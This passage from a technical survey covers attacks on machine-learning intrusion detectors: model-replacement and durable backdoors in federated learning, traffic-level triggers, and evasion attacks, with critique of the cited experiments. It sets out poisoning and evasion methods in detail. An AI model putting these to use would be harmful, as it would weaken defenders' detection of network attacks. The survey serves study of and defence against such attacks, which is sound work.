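The attacker would prefer the new global model to be $X$ itself. Setting $G_{t+1}=X$ and solving for the update to send gives

$$u_{10} = 10\,(X-G_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{9} u_i \;\approx\; 10\,(X-G_t)$$

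The attacker doesn't know the honest updates, so they are left out of the calculation. This causes little error once training has nearly converged, because the honest updates then reflect quirks of each client's data and mostly cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack model replacement.

For example, a parameter might be 0.30 in the global model and 0.50 in the backdoored one. If the honest updates cancel exactly, an unscaled update of +0.20 moves the global value to 0.32, while a scaled update of +2.00 moves it to 0.50. If the honest updates instead add up to −0.10, the scaled update moves it to 0.49, still close to the backdoored value.

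To replace the shared model, a member has to multiply its update by one divided by its weight in the average. A member with 1% of the data has to multiply by 100, while one with 60% only needs a factor of about 1.7. In a small federation of companies, a large member could replace the model with an update that isn't much larger than usual.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on image classification and on predicting the next word in Reddit posts. The attacker needed a scaling factor of about 100 in both tasks. This was because 100 clients took part in each round of word prediction and the server adopted their average in full, while ten took part in image classification and the server moved the model a tenth of the way towards their average. One malicious client in one round raised the ASR to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. When the attacker could take part repeatedly,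 controlling 1% of the clients in the image task worked as well as poisoning the data of 20% of them. In word prediction, the attacker needed 0.01% of the clients to reach an average ASR of 50%, compared with about 2.5% for data poisoning.

But an update ten or a hundred times the usual length is easy to spot, and the server can shorten it. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a length limit cut the ASR of a scaled, single-round attack from 99.4% to zero, but only lowered the ASR of the slow attack with poisoned data from 58.2% to 48.9%. The server can't apply such a limit directly under secure aggregation.

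An attacker who knows about the limit can scale the update only as far as it allows. The backdoor then moves part of the way into the global model, which may be enough. In the word-prediction task, the ASR was still high with factors well below 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe a more general method, in which the attacker trains on

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

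The first loss covers both goals of the backdoor. The second grows as the model becomes more unusual by the server's measure, and α sets the balance between the two losses. This lets the attacker adapt to the server's check, but only if the attacker knows the check or guesses it correctly.

### When the attacker leaves

Honest clients usually continue training after the attacker leaves, and their updates tend to erase the backdoor. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with a backdoor that depends on one parameter. The attacker has raised the parameter's value, but honest clients may lower it in any later round, so the chance that the backdoor survives shrinks with every round. *Neurotoxin* measures durability as a "lifespan", the number of rounds after the attacker leaves for which the ASR stays above a threshold, usually 50%.

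How long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on when the attacker plants it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in very early rounds soon disappeared, because honest updates are large then and overwrite them. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted after the first 1,000 tended to last much longer. An intrusion detector that trains continuously spends most of its time in that later stage.

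Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last longer by keeping it out of the small number of parameters where honest updates make most of their changes. The attacker identifies these parameters from how the global model changed in the previous round, which any participating client can see. In a word-prediction test, the ASR of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds, while Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. *SDBA* (2024) develops the same idea.

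*Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) examines how the honest clients' data affects how long a backdoor lasts. Suppose an attacker wants green cars classified as birds. Images of other cars, called interferers, erase the backdoor because training on them leads the model to classify similar images as cars. Images of birds, called facilitators, help preserve it. The backdoor lasted much longer when the researchers removed the interferers from the honest clients' data, and it faded sooner when they removed the facilitators. Chameleon's attack trains the malicious model to place the triggered images closer to the facilitators and further from the interferers.

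For a backdoor that passes triggered floods as benign, the interferers would be ordinary floods and the facilitators would be benign traffic. Every site has plenty of benign traffic, but some sites record almost no floods. The clinics in the earlier example might therefore do little to erase this backdoor, and could even help preserve it. This is an inference from experiments on images, and Dai and Li's tests with non-IID data are inconclusive. Chameleon's lifespan was 661 rounds at a Dirichlet α of 0.9, 261 at 0.5 and 393 at 0.2.

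Defences shortened the lifespans considerably. The table shows how many rounds the ASR stayed above 50% in one of Dai and Li's image tasks. Krum and FLAME are two of the combining rules from the WeiDetect comparison.

| Server's defence | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 133 | 112 | 661 |
| Length limit and Krum | 57 | 53 | 72 |
| Length limit and FLAME | 17 | 30 | 102 |

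Neurotoxin did slightly worse than the ordinary backdoor in the first two rows, although its designers had reported that it usually lasts two to five times as long. A retest by Dao and colleagues may explain part of the difference. It found that the benefit of both Neurotoxin and Chameleon depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. When their data differs, each client avoids different parameters, so together they spread the backdoor into parameters that honest clients change. An intruder in several companies would have to copy training data between them to get the full benefit.

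The server's learning rate, which controls how far the global model moves each round, also affects backdoors. When Dao and colleagues set it high, the attacker could plant a backdoor quickly, but the model also lost it quickly afterwards. A rate of 0.1 slowed both the planting and the loss. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

Later attacks also change the trigger. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on many combinations of trigger parts so that it learns a more complete pattern. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps adjusting the trigger during training so that the model's output with the trigger differs as much as possible from its output without it. Training by honest clients should then interfere less with the backdoor. This method changes pixel values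 freely in images, but an attacker can't change network traffic freely because the traffic still has to work.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most relevant recent test for a federation of companies, though it uses surveillance video rather than network traffic. Four agencies train an anomaly detector together, and all take part in every round. One of the four is malicious and labels anomalies in dark scenes as normal, confining its updates to rarely changed parameters. *STAIN-FL* compares continuous attacks with attacks in only some rounds.

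| Attack under FedAvg | Average drop in ordinary accuracy | Peak ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 7.5% | 77.1% |
| In some rounds only | 1.7% | 56.7% |

The continuous attack was stronger but faded sooner. When the attacker used the smallest share of parameters, the ASR settled below 25% after 53 rounds for the continuous attack and 250 rounds for the occasional one. This suggests that an attacker who strikes only occasionally is harder to notice and harder to get rid of. But 25% is a low threshold, and any detector will miss some anomalies in dark scenes, so part of the slower decline may be ordinary error.

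A backdoor can partly survive after the attack stops. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) tested a network of 16 nodes that exchange models directly, without a server. One node attacked and then stopped for 80 rounds. The attack success rate among the honest nodes fell by only 30 percentage points during the pause and recovered quickly when the attack resumed.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, try to use forgetting as a defence. The model's owner picks one trainer at random for each turn. In the case that favours the defender, the attacker needs several turns in a row to plant the backdoor, and enough honest turns afterwards erase it. If a tenth of the trainers are malicious and the attacker needs five consecutive turns, the chance of the attacker getting any particular five is 1 in 100,000. The researchers prove that the attacker's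 chance of success falls towards zero if the owner also checks some of the updates and, after catching a trainer, picks that trainer less often. In their experiments, checking 10% of the steps was enough to suppress the backdoors.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to federated learning, where honest and malicious updates arrive in the same round. A malicious company that joins every round can renew its backdoor each time, and an infected camera can keep sending poisoned traffic to its gateway until someone cleans it. Forgetting helps only after someone has removed the attacker, and even then it takes time. None of these durability experiments used network traffic, so the lifespans are only a rough guide. But if a federation trained one round a day, a backdoor with Neurotoxin's 67-round lifespan would still let most of the chosen attack traffic through two months after the operator had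 cleaned the camera.

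## Triggers that can exist in network traffic

Many backdoor experiments use images, where a trigger is easy to add. The attacker stamps the same small patch on every picture, and the model takes the patch's pixels directly as input. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) also describes triggers that a person can wear, such as eyeglasses or a scarf. Like the patch, these leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

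Network traffic strongly limits the triggers an attacker can use, because most detectors take features calculated from the packets as input. To give a flow an average packet length of 700 bytes, the attacker has to send packets that average 700 bytes, and those packets still have to carry out the attack.

### What a trigger in traffic has to do

*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical security company that sells trained detectors containing a backdoor, so training is central rather than federated. The trigger uses the time-to-live (TTL), a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. The packets of a benign flow normally all arrive with the same TTL. To create the trigger, the attacker changes the TTL of the first packet by one.

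Suppose the first of a flow's ten packets has a TTL of 65 and the other nine have a TTL of 64. The standard deviation of the TTL is then 0.3, whereas a benign flow would have zero. Each router lowers every packet's TTL by the same amount, so the difference remains when the packets arrive.

Changing the TTL can act as a trigger only if the detector uses a feature that the change affects. DÏoT doesn't record the TTL, so it couldn't learn this trigger. Bachl and colleagues added TTL features to a standard feature set because those features looked easy to exploit, and they advise against giving a detector every available feature. A flow with a single packet, like many scan attempts, can't carry the trigger because its TTL doesn't vary. A proxy in front of the sensor would also remove the trigger, because it would send new packets with its own TTLs.

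The altered traffic also has to obey the protocol and leave the attack working. A TTL of 65 is as valid as 64 and makes no difference to a flood's target. But the wrong TCP flags can stop a connection from opening, and long pauses between packets make a flood too slow to overwhelm its target.

The attacker must also control the feature. A sender sets the TTL of its own packets but not of the replies, and many feature sets describe the two directions separately. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, assume that an attacker can insert traffic but can't modify or remove existing traffic. When a feature summarises everything a machine sends in half a minute, such an attacker can raise a count but not lower it.

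A trigger that is rare in benign traffic helps the attacker. Only seven of more than two million flows in the UNSW-NB15 dataset had a varying TTL, as did 965 of more than 2.3 million in CICIDS2017. In Bachl and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked on 99.8% to 100% of triggered attacks, while accuracy on ordinary traffic was 98.9% to 99.8%. But a rare trigger may also be easier to remove. Cutting little-used branches from a random forest reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero on UNSW-NB15, but only to about 30% on CICIDS2017, where more ordinary flows resemble triggered ones.

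The study's code repository, *ids-backdoor* by TU Wien's CN Group, contains the backdoored data as a ready-made feature table. An attacker could almost certainly send flows with this trigger because the rule for changing the packets is so simple, but the experiments used recorded datasets and didn't test triggered attacks on a live network.

### Fixed values in a few features

The simplest kind of trigger sets a few features to fixed values. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) call this a replacement trigger, while an addition trigger adds an amount to the existing value. They used the TTL, as Bachl and colleagues had, and poisoned 1% of a set of flow records from simulated attacks on a small company. The highest TTL in a flow was normally between 62 and 64, and the trigger set it to 66. The backdoored model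 detected 91.3% of ordinary attack flows but only 5.2% of those with the trigger. When the trigger also set the lowest TTL to 61, the model detected none of the attack flows with the trigger.

Høyheim and colleagues edited the flow records, but chose features that a sender can easily change through packets. Their trigger is still harder to produce than the one from 2019. The value must be exact when the packets reach the sensor, so the attacker has to know how many routers they will cross.

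Timing triggers show more clearly what can go wrong in a feature table. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin et al., 2026) tested a detector that stores old training examples and reuses them whenever it learns new attacks. The attacker can write to this store and changes 14 statistics about the gaps between packets. The argument that this trigger is realistic is that an attacker can produce it by pacing packets.

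But the 14 statistics don't include the flow's duration. If a flow has 11 packets and lasts 20 seconds, the mean gap is two seconds. Raising the mean gap to five seconds in the table without changing the duration or number of packets produces a record of a flow that can't exist. Actually slowing the packets to that rate would stretch the flow to 50 seconds and change other features too, and the backdoor might respond less strongly. It would also weaken the floods that the trigger is meant to hide.

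In six of nine tests, Ariffin and colleagues estimated an attack success rate between 95% and 100%. The other three estimates were between 150% and 220%, which is impossible because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The calculation divided the extra misses by the number of newly triggered samples, but in two of these three tests the test data still contained triggered samples from earlier rounds. The third test had so few newly triggered samples that ordinary variation between models could explain the excess.

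Ordinary accuracy never fell below 97%, but macro-F1 dropped from 0.996 to 0.893 with the largest store, and an operator who tracked macro-F1 could well notice. By comparison, flipping the labels of every stored example cut accuracy to about 0.5%.

### A false position in a federation of vehicles

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) tests a fixed trigger in a federation without a server. Vehicles broadcast short safety messages with their position, speed and acceleration, and each vehicle's model classifies the messages it receives as malicious or benign. The models are trained to detect message flooding. After each round of local training, vehicles send their models to their neighbours and average the models they receive.

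The trigger is a reported position of (0,0), which takes up two of the 22 features. The attacker sets this position in some of a vehicle's malicious training samples and relabels them as benign. The first test used one vehicle that trained alone.

| Share of training data selected for poisoning | Triggered malicious messages classified as benign | Ordinary malicious messages classified as benign |
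|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 26.8% |
| 3% | 83.5% | 31.1% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 26.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 65.3% |

The first row gives a baseline that many backdoor studies leave out. Without poisoning, the false position made a malicious message less likely to pass, so the later success comes from the backdoor rather than the altered position. The last row shows that too much poison also damages ordinary detection.

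Sharing models made the attack much harder. To reach an average success rate of 90%, the attacker had to poison 70 of the 94 vehicles that had data. Poisoning ten vehicles would have gained the attacker very little, because the success rate was just over 20% and the lone vehicle missed a larger share of ordinary malicious messages anyway.

The experiment changed a table of features from a simulated network rather than the traffic itself. An attacker could make the same change in real traffic fairly easily, because the sender writes its own position into each message and a false position doesn't weaken a flood. Other features could still reveal the attacker. For example, the trigger doesn't change the angle from which a message arrives, so a receiver could notice that the angle and the position disagree. Demir and colleagues tested a filter for unusual positions, which improved detection of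 triggered attacks by 38.8% on average, but they had told the filter which two features to check.

### Triggers fitted to the data

A fixed value is easy to spot once someone looks for it. GABAttack, which Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues (2023) presented in *Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification*, instead searches for a trigger that suits the data and the model. A genetic algorithm starts with a set of candidate triggers, each a choice of features and values. It keeps mostly the best ones, combines and randomly changes them, and repeats. The score for each candidate is

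$$f = \text{ASR} - \gamma \,(\text{loss of ordinary accuracy})$$

where γ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed.

The researchers call the triggers "input-tailored", and in principle the search could find a separate trigger for each flow. But in the experiments, each malicious client ran the search on its whole training set and used the trigger it found. The triggers differed between clients, which could help them evade a defence that looks for one common pattern, but the study didn't test any server defence.

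The detector sorted flows from the Moore dataset by type, such as web, mail or attack traffic, using 216 features. Ten clients took part in each round, and their data were IID. A malicious client could poison up to half of its data. The average ASR, here the share of triggered flows that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class, was 99.98% in the round of the attack and 98.73% and 98.20% in the next two. Two rounds are too few to tell how long the backdoor would last. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of clients that were malicious, which is 10% in the text but 20% and 50% in the captions of the result plots, so there may have been one, two or five attackers among ten clients.

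The bigger problem is that the score doesn't measure whether packets could produce the trigger. The search can choose any of the 216 features, including ones the attacker doesn't control, and it can set a minimum above the corresponding maximum. Nazzal and colleagues wrote the trigger only into the feature table, so they showed that a federated traffic classifier can learn such a pattern, but not that anyone could send traffic that produces it.

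### Triggers made of extra traffic

Building a trigger from existing traffic is more realistic. Severi and colleagues attacked classifiers that summarise connection logs, with one data point for each machine, port and 30-second window. They identified the features that most influence the classifier, then looked for a series of real botnet connections that produces suitable values for those features. The attacker's software makes these connections alongside benign activity so that the classifier learns to associate them with benign traffic.

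This is a clean-label attack because it doesn't require anyone to change a label. In a federated system, an infected device can't relabel its attack traffic, but it can add a trigger to its benign traffic, which an honest client may then label benign. A compromised camera could therefore, in principle, plant a backdoor in a supervised detector.

The attack success rate against a model built from decision trees reached 70% with 0.1% of the training points poisoned and 95% with 1% poisoned. Severi and colleagues counted only points that a clean model had classified correctly, so ordinary misses don't inflate these figures. On average, F1 on clean data changed by less than 0.037.

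The same kind of attack can be strong with one set of features and almost useless with another. In another test, where an autoencoder condensed blocks of 100 connections into features, the attack success rate was only 6.6% at 1% poisoning and 63.4% at 10%. A defender shouldn't rely on this effect for protection.

The triggers in this study were connections in logs, which are closer to real traffic than a feature table is. But related connections may fall into different time windows, and a variant that generates part of the log entries could produce connections that TCP doesn't allow.

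In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) edited packet captures, which are recordings of raw traffic, by adding short bursts of extra packets that resemble the device's own. An extractor then computed 115 features, many of them running statistics about the traffic from one address. The extra packets shift these statistics, so the attacker can change the features without access to the extractor.

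Careless insertion of a trigger can leave signs, such as reused ports or acknowledgements of data that was never sent. Wireshark, a standard program for inspecting traffic, warns about both, but the researchers report that it gave no warnings about their finished packets. This is good evidence that the trigger can exist as packets and still be present after a real extractor processes them.

This was again a clean-label attack, and the poison came from a single device unless stated otherwise. The tests covered attacks on an industrial control system and on household-type devices. Seven of the eight individual attack types had an ASR between 78% and 98%. Mirai had an ASR of 39%, possibly because each device contributed few packets. The abstract says poisoning 1% of the data or less is enough, but these results come from poisoning 2%. Other experiments used between 0.5% and 10%, and the comparison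 of model designs used 10%.

For comparison, Chathoth and Lee flipped labels until every attack passed without a trigger, which required flipping between 15% and 80% of the labels. Testing the same triggered attacks on a clean model would have been a more useful comparison. The extra packets might make even a clean model more likely to classify an attack as benign, and part of the ASR would then come from evasion. This is less of a concern with Severi and colleagues' triggers because they come from botnet traffic, and there is no obvious reason why a clean model would classify that as benign.

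*PCAP-Backdoor* edited recorded traffic, so its results don't show how a live network or a firewall would treat the extra packets. The training was also centralized. In a federation of 20 clients with equal amounts of data, 2% of all training data is 40% of one client's data. If all the poisoned data has to come from one client, that client's update will stand out much more than the 2% figure suggests, and averaging will weaken it. The small percentages in these two studies therefore don't mean that a federation is equally easy to backdoor.

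### When the attack is its own trigger

Nguyen and colleagues' backdoor in DÏoT meets all the conditions on a traffic trigger, because the attacker adds nothing to the attack traffic. The backdoor makes the detector accept Mirai traffic. The researchers had recorded that traffic from infected devices, so this backdoor has some of the best evidence that its traffic can exist.

The Mirai backdoor may not have a trigger at all. *Beyond Corner Patches* gives the standard definition of a trigger as a secret pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer while performance on clean inputs stays high. One can test for a trigger by sending the same attack with and without the pattern. For example, a flood with a constant TTL raises an alarm, but the same flood with an altered first packet doesn't. This test is impossible for the Mirai backdoor because removing the pattern removes the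 attack. The pattern also isn't secret, and performance on clean inputs falls as soon as the test data include Mirai.

By this definition, the Mirai backdoor has no trigger. It is closer to the single-class label flip, because testing on ordinary examples of the affected attack can reveal either one. A backdoor leaves ordinary test results unchanged only when the attacker can separate the trigger from the attack.

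A backdoor can have a trigger even if the attacker adds nothing to the traffic. Fenaux and colleagues distinguish artificial triggers from semantic ones, which use natural features of the input, such as a car's green colour. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) suggests that a rare operating state could serve as a semantic trigger for connected devices. For example, a detector might classify floods as benign only while a factory's machines are starting up. The same flood would raise an alarm an hour later, so the start-up is the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to alter any packets but does have to cause the start-up or wait for it.

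Some attacks are already called "triggerless", as in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), which concerns vertical federated learning, where participants hold different features of the same records. An evaluation of a TTL or start-up trigger can use the same model's miss rate without the trigger as its baseline, but an evaluation of the Mirai backdoor needs a model trained without the poison. The original DÏoT, which missed 4.4% of windows of attack traffic, can serve as a rough baseline.

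## Evasion: changing the traffic and leaving the detector alone

A trigger only gets traffic past a detector that someone has already backdoored. Evasion works against a detector that nobody has tampered with.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe evasion as a constrained search for a small change that turns a malicious verdict into a benign one. A detector gives a flow with features $x$ a score $h_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. The attacker wants the change $\delta$ that solves

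$$\min_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta\in\Omega, \qquad f(x)=\max_{i\neq\text{benign}} h_i(x)\;-\;h_{\text{benign}}(x)$$

Here $f$ is the highest attack-class score minus the benign-class score, so the detector labels the flow benign once $f$ falls below zero. $\Omega$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, $\Omega$ usually limits the size of the change so that a person won't notice it, but for traffic it matters more which features the attacker can change, and in which direction.

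Take an invented detector that computes $f$ as a weighted sum of three features. The flow is part of a password-guessing attack.

| Feature | Weight | What the attacker can do | Original flow | Altered flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration in seconds | −0.5 | Raise or lower it | 2 | 5 |
| Kilobytes sent | −1.0 | Only raise it, by padding packets | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Replies from the target | +0.4 | Nothing | 10 | 10 |
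| **Value of $f$** | | | **2.5** | **−0.1** |

The target sends the replies, so the attacker cannot cut them from ten to three, which alone would lower $f$ to −0.3. Instead, the attacker slows the flow and pads it. If the detector treated extra bytes as a sign of attack, with a weight of +1.0, padding would raise $f$. The attacker would then have to stretch the flow beyond nine seconds, and the password guessing would take more than four times as long.

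### How much the attacker has to know

With white-box access, the attacker has the model and its parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives the effect on $f$ of a small change in each feature. In the example, the gradient is the three weights. A malicious client in a federation has white-box access because every client receives the model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, consider such access unrealistic because operators don't publish how their detectors are configured, but that reasoning applies only to outsiders.

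An attacker with query access sends many variants of an attack and uses the detector's responses to improve the next one. The attacker needs to see the detector's scores, or at least its verdicts, but an intrusion detector normally reports to its operator and not to the sender. The attack can also take a very large number of queries. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) ran a simple query attack on a random forest for seven categories of attack traffic. It took ten queries in total for one category, but between about 2,000 and 329,000 for each of the other six, which an operator who logs queries would almost certainly notice.

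A transfer attack requires no contact with the detector. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar traffic, finds a change that fools it, and hopes the same change fools the real detector. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider can realistically get some of the training data from public websites that host malicious traffic, and can guess some of the features from free extraction tools. Their transfer attack succeeded 70% of the time on average. They attribute transfer to different models learning the same fragile features. They also found that a model trained only on such features could still be highly accurate, so high accuracy is not evidence that a detector is hard to evade.

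An attacker may not need a model to evade detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a detector. The same work considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical kind of evasion. Such changes, like padding packets or slowing an attack down, are easy to try. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that intruders don't use gradients, because a successful evasion raises no alarm and few victims would learn how it was done.

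### From a feature table to real packets

The example changed feature values directly, but an attacker has to send packets. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on attacks that modify real objects. They developed these constraints mainly for software, and the table applies them to traffic.

| Constraint | What it requires | Example in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | A sender can pad its own packets but not the target's replies |
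| Preserved semantics | The attack still does its job | A slowed flood must still overwhelm its target |
| Plausibility | The result looks ordinary to a person | An analyst who opens the recording finds nothing odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives any processing before the model | A proxy may rebuild the packets and remove the padding |

Meeting these constraints usually changes other features too. Write $z$ for the original traffic, $T$ for what the attacker does to it and $\varphi$ for the program that extracts the features. The attacker wants the features $x+\delta$ but gets

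$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta$$

Pierazzi and colleagues call $\eta$ the side-effect features. Suppose the server in the example sends two extra replies to keep the slower connection open. Each reply adds 0.4, so $f$ rises from −0.1 to 0.7 and the detector flags the flow. A side effect can also help the attacker, but calculating it in advance is generally infeasible.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack requires an allowed change to the features that evades the detector, but that such a change doesn't guarantee a real attack. It would if the attacker could set every feature to any allowed value, as with the pixels of an image, but nobody can do that with traffic. An experiment on a feature table can therefore reveal a weakness in the model, but its success rate overstates how often an attacker would succeed over a network.

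Many experiments don't even keep the feature values consistent with each other. The five attacks in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) changed network features without checking that they still fit together, although the number of packets limits the possible values for bytes per packet. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforced eight such relations, but according to its limitations section, a matching sequence of packets may still not exist, and some of the altered features depend partly on the victim's responses.

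In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used PANDA, an attack that turns 235 packets into an image with one row of black and white pixels per packet. It then changes only the pixels that encode the time between packets. In principle, the image can be converted back into traffic, but when the researchers saved the altered traffic as packets and read it in again, the detector's score returned almost to its original, malicious value. They explain that the saved times must be whole microseconds and must move forward. The strength of the attack probably also contributed, because it could change a zero or a one to a half, which no real timestamp contains.

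Evasion is still possible. Pierazzi and colleagues built working Android malware that met their constraints by adding code from harmless apps. It evaded a leading malware classifier and a hardened version that spreads its decision over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Each evasive app took a few minutes on average to create. Attackers may have less freedom to alter network attacks, because extra code needn't interfere with malware, but delays weaken a flood.

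### Evading detectors from outside

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, tested a transfer attack against detectors for connected devices. They split two public datasets, Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, in half. The defender trained its detectors on one half and the attacker trained substitutes on the other. Each side used four types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours (which compares a flow with the most similar known flows) and XGBoost (which builds many trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones).

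The attack could directly change only three of the 13 features: duration, packets sent and bytes sent. Five others, such as packets per second, were calculated from the rest. The remaining five, including the target's replies and the port numbers, stayed fixed. The attack made a malicious flow more like the average benign flow until the substitute model classified it as benign.

Before the attack, all the models scored above 90% on precision, recall and F1. Afterwards, the defender's k-nearest neighbours model detected 49% of the altered flows on average, its two simpler tree models just over half, and XGBoost 64%. Some kinds of attack evaded detection far more often than average. XGBoost's detection of floods sent from many machines at once fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. The changes to the traffic were often small. On ToN-IoT, flow durations shifted by about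 a second or less on average.

This is better evidence than an attack that changes every feature, but the test still favours the attacker. Both halves of each dataset came from the same test network, while a real outsider would have to build an imitation of the victim's network and record traffic there. The method may also reduce the number of packets or bytes, and a flood with fewer packets does less damage. Debicha and colleagues describe how a sender could make each change, but they tested altered flow records and didn't replay the attacks on a network.

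Ennaji and colleagues looked at an earlier step in the detector, where it sorts packets into time windows and computes features for each one. An attacker can move some of its own packets into a neighbouring window by slightly shifting their timing. This changes the features of both windows without changing the packets' contents. The researchers call the resulting false picture of the industrial process a "phantom state". The attack requires no queries, no substitute model and no recording of benign traffic.

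They worked with packet recordings from two industrial datasets and recomputed the features after every change, so the altered features came from packets. Detection fell sharply for some kinds of traffic, especially where flows extended over several windows, and hardly changed for others. Larger shifts were more effective but easier to catch with timing checks. Part of the attack's success came from emptying windows, which left the detector with no record to classify. In direct comparisons, a query attack fooled the detector more often, but it could use feature values that real traffic might never produce.

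### Language models against decision trees

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, asked whether a language model is harder to evade than a conventional detector. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that they fine-tuned to read each flow as text, with the name and value of every feature. The attack moved each malicious flow part of the way towards the average benign flow $\mu$:

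$$x'(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)\,x+\varepsilon\,\mu$$

If an attack flow lasts two seconds and the average benign flow lasts twelve, a strength of $\varepsilon=0.2$ lengthens the attack flow to four seconds. The attack changed 23 of the 29 features in this way, keeping packet and byte counts as whole numbers and allowing no negative values. The test set had 15,000 altered attack flows and 15,000 unaltered benign flows from the UNSW-NB15 dataset.

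| Strength $\varepsilon$ | F1 of XGBoost | F1 of RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 |

At a strength of 0.2, XGBoost detected only 45% of the attacks, an attack success rate of 55%. RoBERTa still detected about 94%, an estimate based on its F1 and false-alarm rate. It raised false alarms on only 0.8% of benign flows, so it wasn't flagging everything, a possibility that testing on attack flows alone couldn't have ruled out.

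Atif and Ali suggest that XGBoost's scores are uneven because its trees split data at fixed thresholds. A flow that crosses one threshold can look benign, and a larger change may take it across another that makes it look malicious again. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it.

The language model, RoBERTa, did much worse on an unfamiliar network. When both models trained on UNSW-NB15 and classified traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.812 and RoBERTa 0.658. RoBERTa flagged 78% of the benign flows as attacks. When the models trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and classified traffic from UNSW-NB15, both missed more than 96% of the attacks. RoBERTa was also about 5,800 times slower, which would rule it out as the only detector on a busy link.

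These results give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real danger. Many of the altered flows may be impossible to produce with real packets, but an attacker who aimed for a similar benign flow instead of the overall average might do better. The RoBERTa figures also come from a single training run.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found an even larger gap between two other types of model. The smallest change they tested cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%, while a convolutional neural network kept 95.5%. They also blame the hard thresholds in trees. But their features included each flow's identifier and timestamp, so the forest may have learned when each attack took place in the recording. A slight shift in the timestamp would then be enough to make it misclassify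 the flow, but an attacker gains little from that on a live network. Accuracy also counts a flood mislabelled as a scan as an error, even though the detector would still raise an alarm.

XGBoost was the hardest to evade of the four models Debicha and colleagues tested, so tree-based models aren't always the weakest choice. How easily a detector can be evaded seems to depend on the features and the attack as much as on the type of model.

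Some models are sensitive to any change in their input, so a high success rate does not by itself show that an attack is clever. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared a transfer attack with random noise of the same maximum size. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from infected household devices, the largest attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct verdicts, but noise alone changed 26.1%. For another model on CICIDS2017, the attack was only 0.6 percentage points better than noise. Here too, the attack could change every feature, even if the resulting traffic could not exist.

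### Training on altered traffic

The best-known defence is adversarial training. The defender alters attack flows as an evader would, keeps their correct labels and trains the detector on them. In the notation of the earlier sections, the defender looks for the model that solves

$$\min_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Omega}\;\ell\big(G(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the evader searches for the most damaging change to a flow, and in the outer minimum, the defender tries to classify the changed flow correctly. The method requires a lot of computation because each training step includes an attack. Debicha and colleagues add that the method often lowers accuracy on benign inputs, though they cite earlier studies for this and didn't test it themselves.

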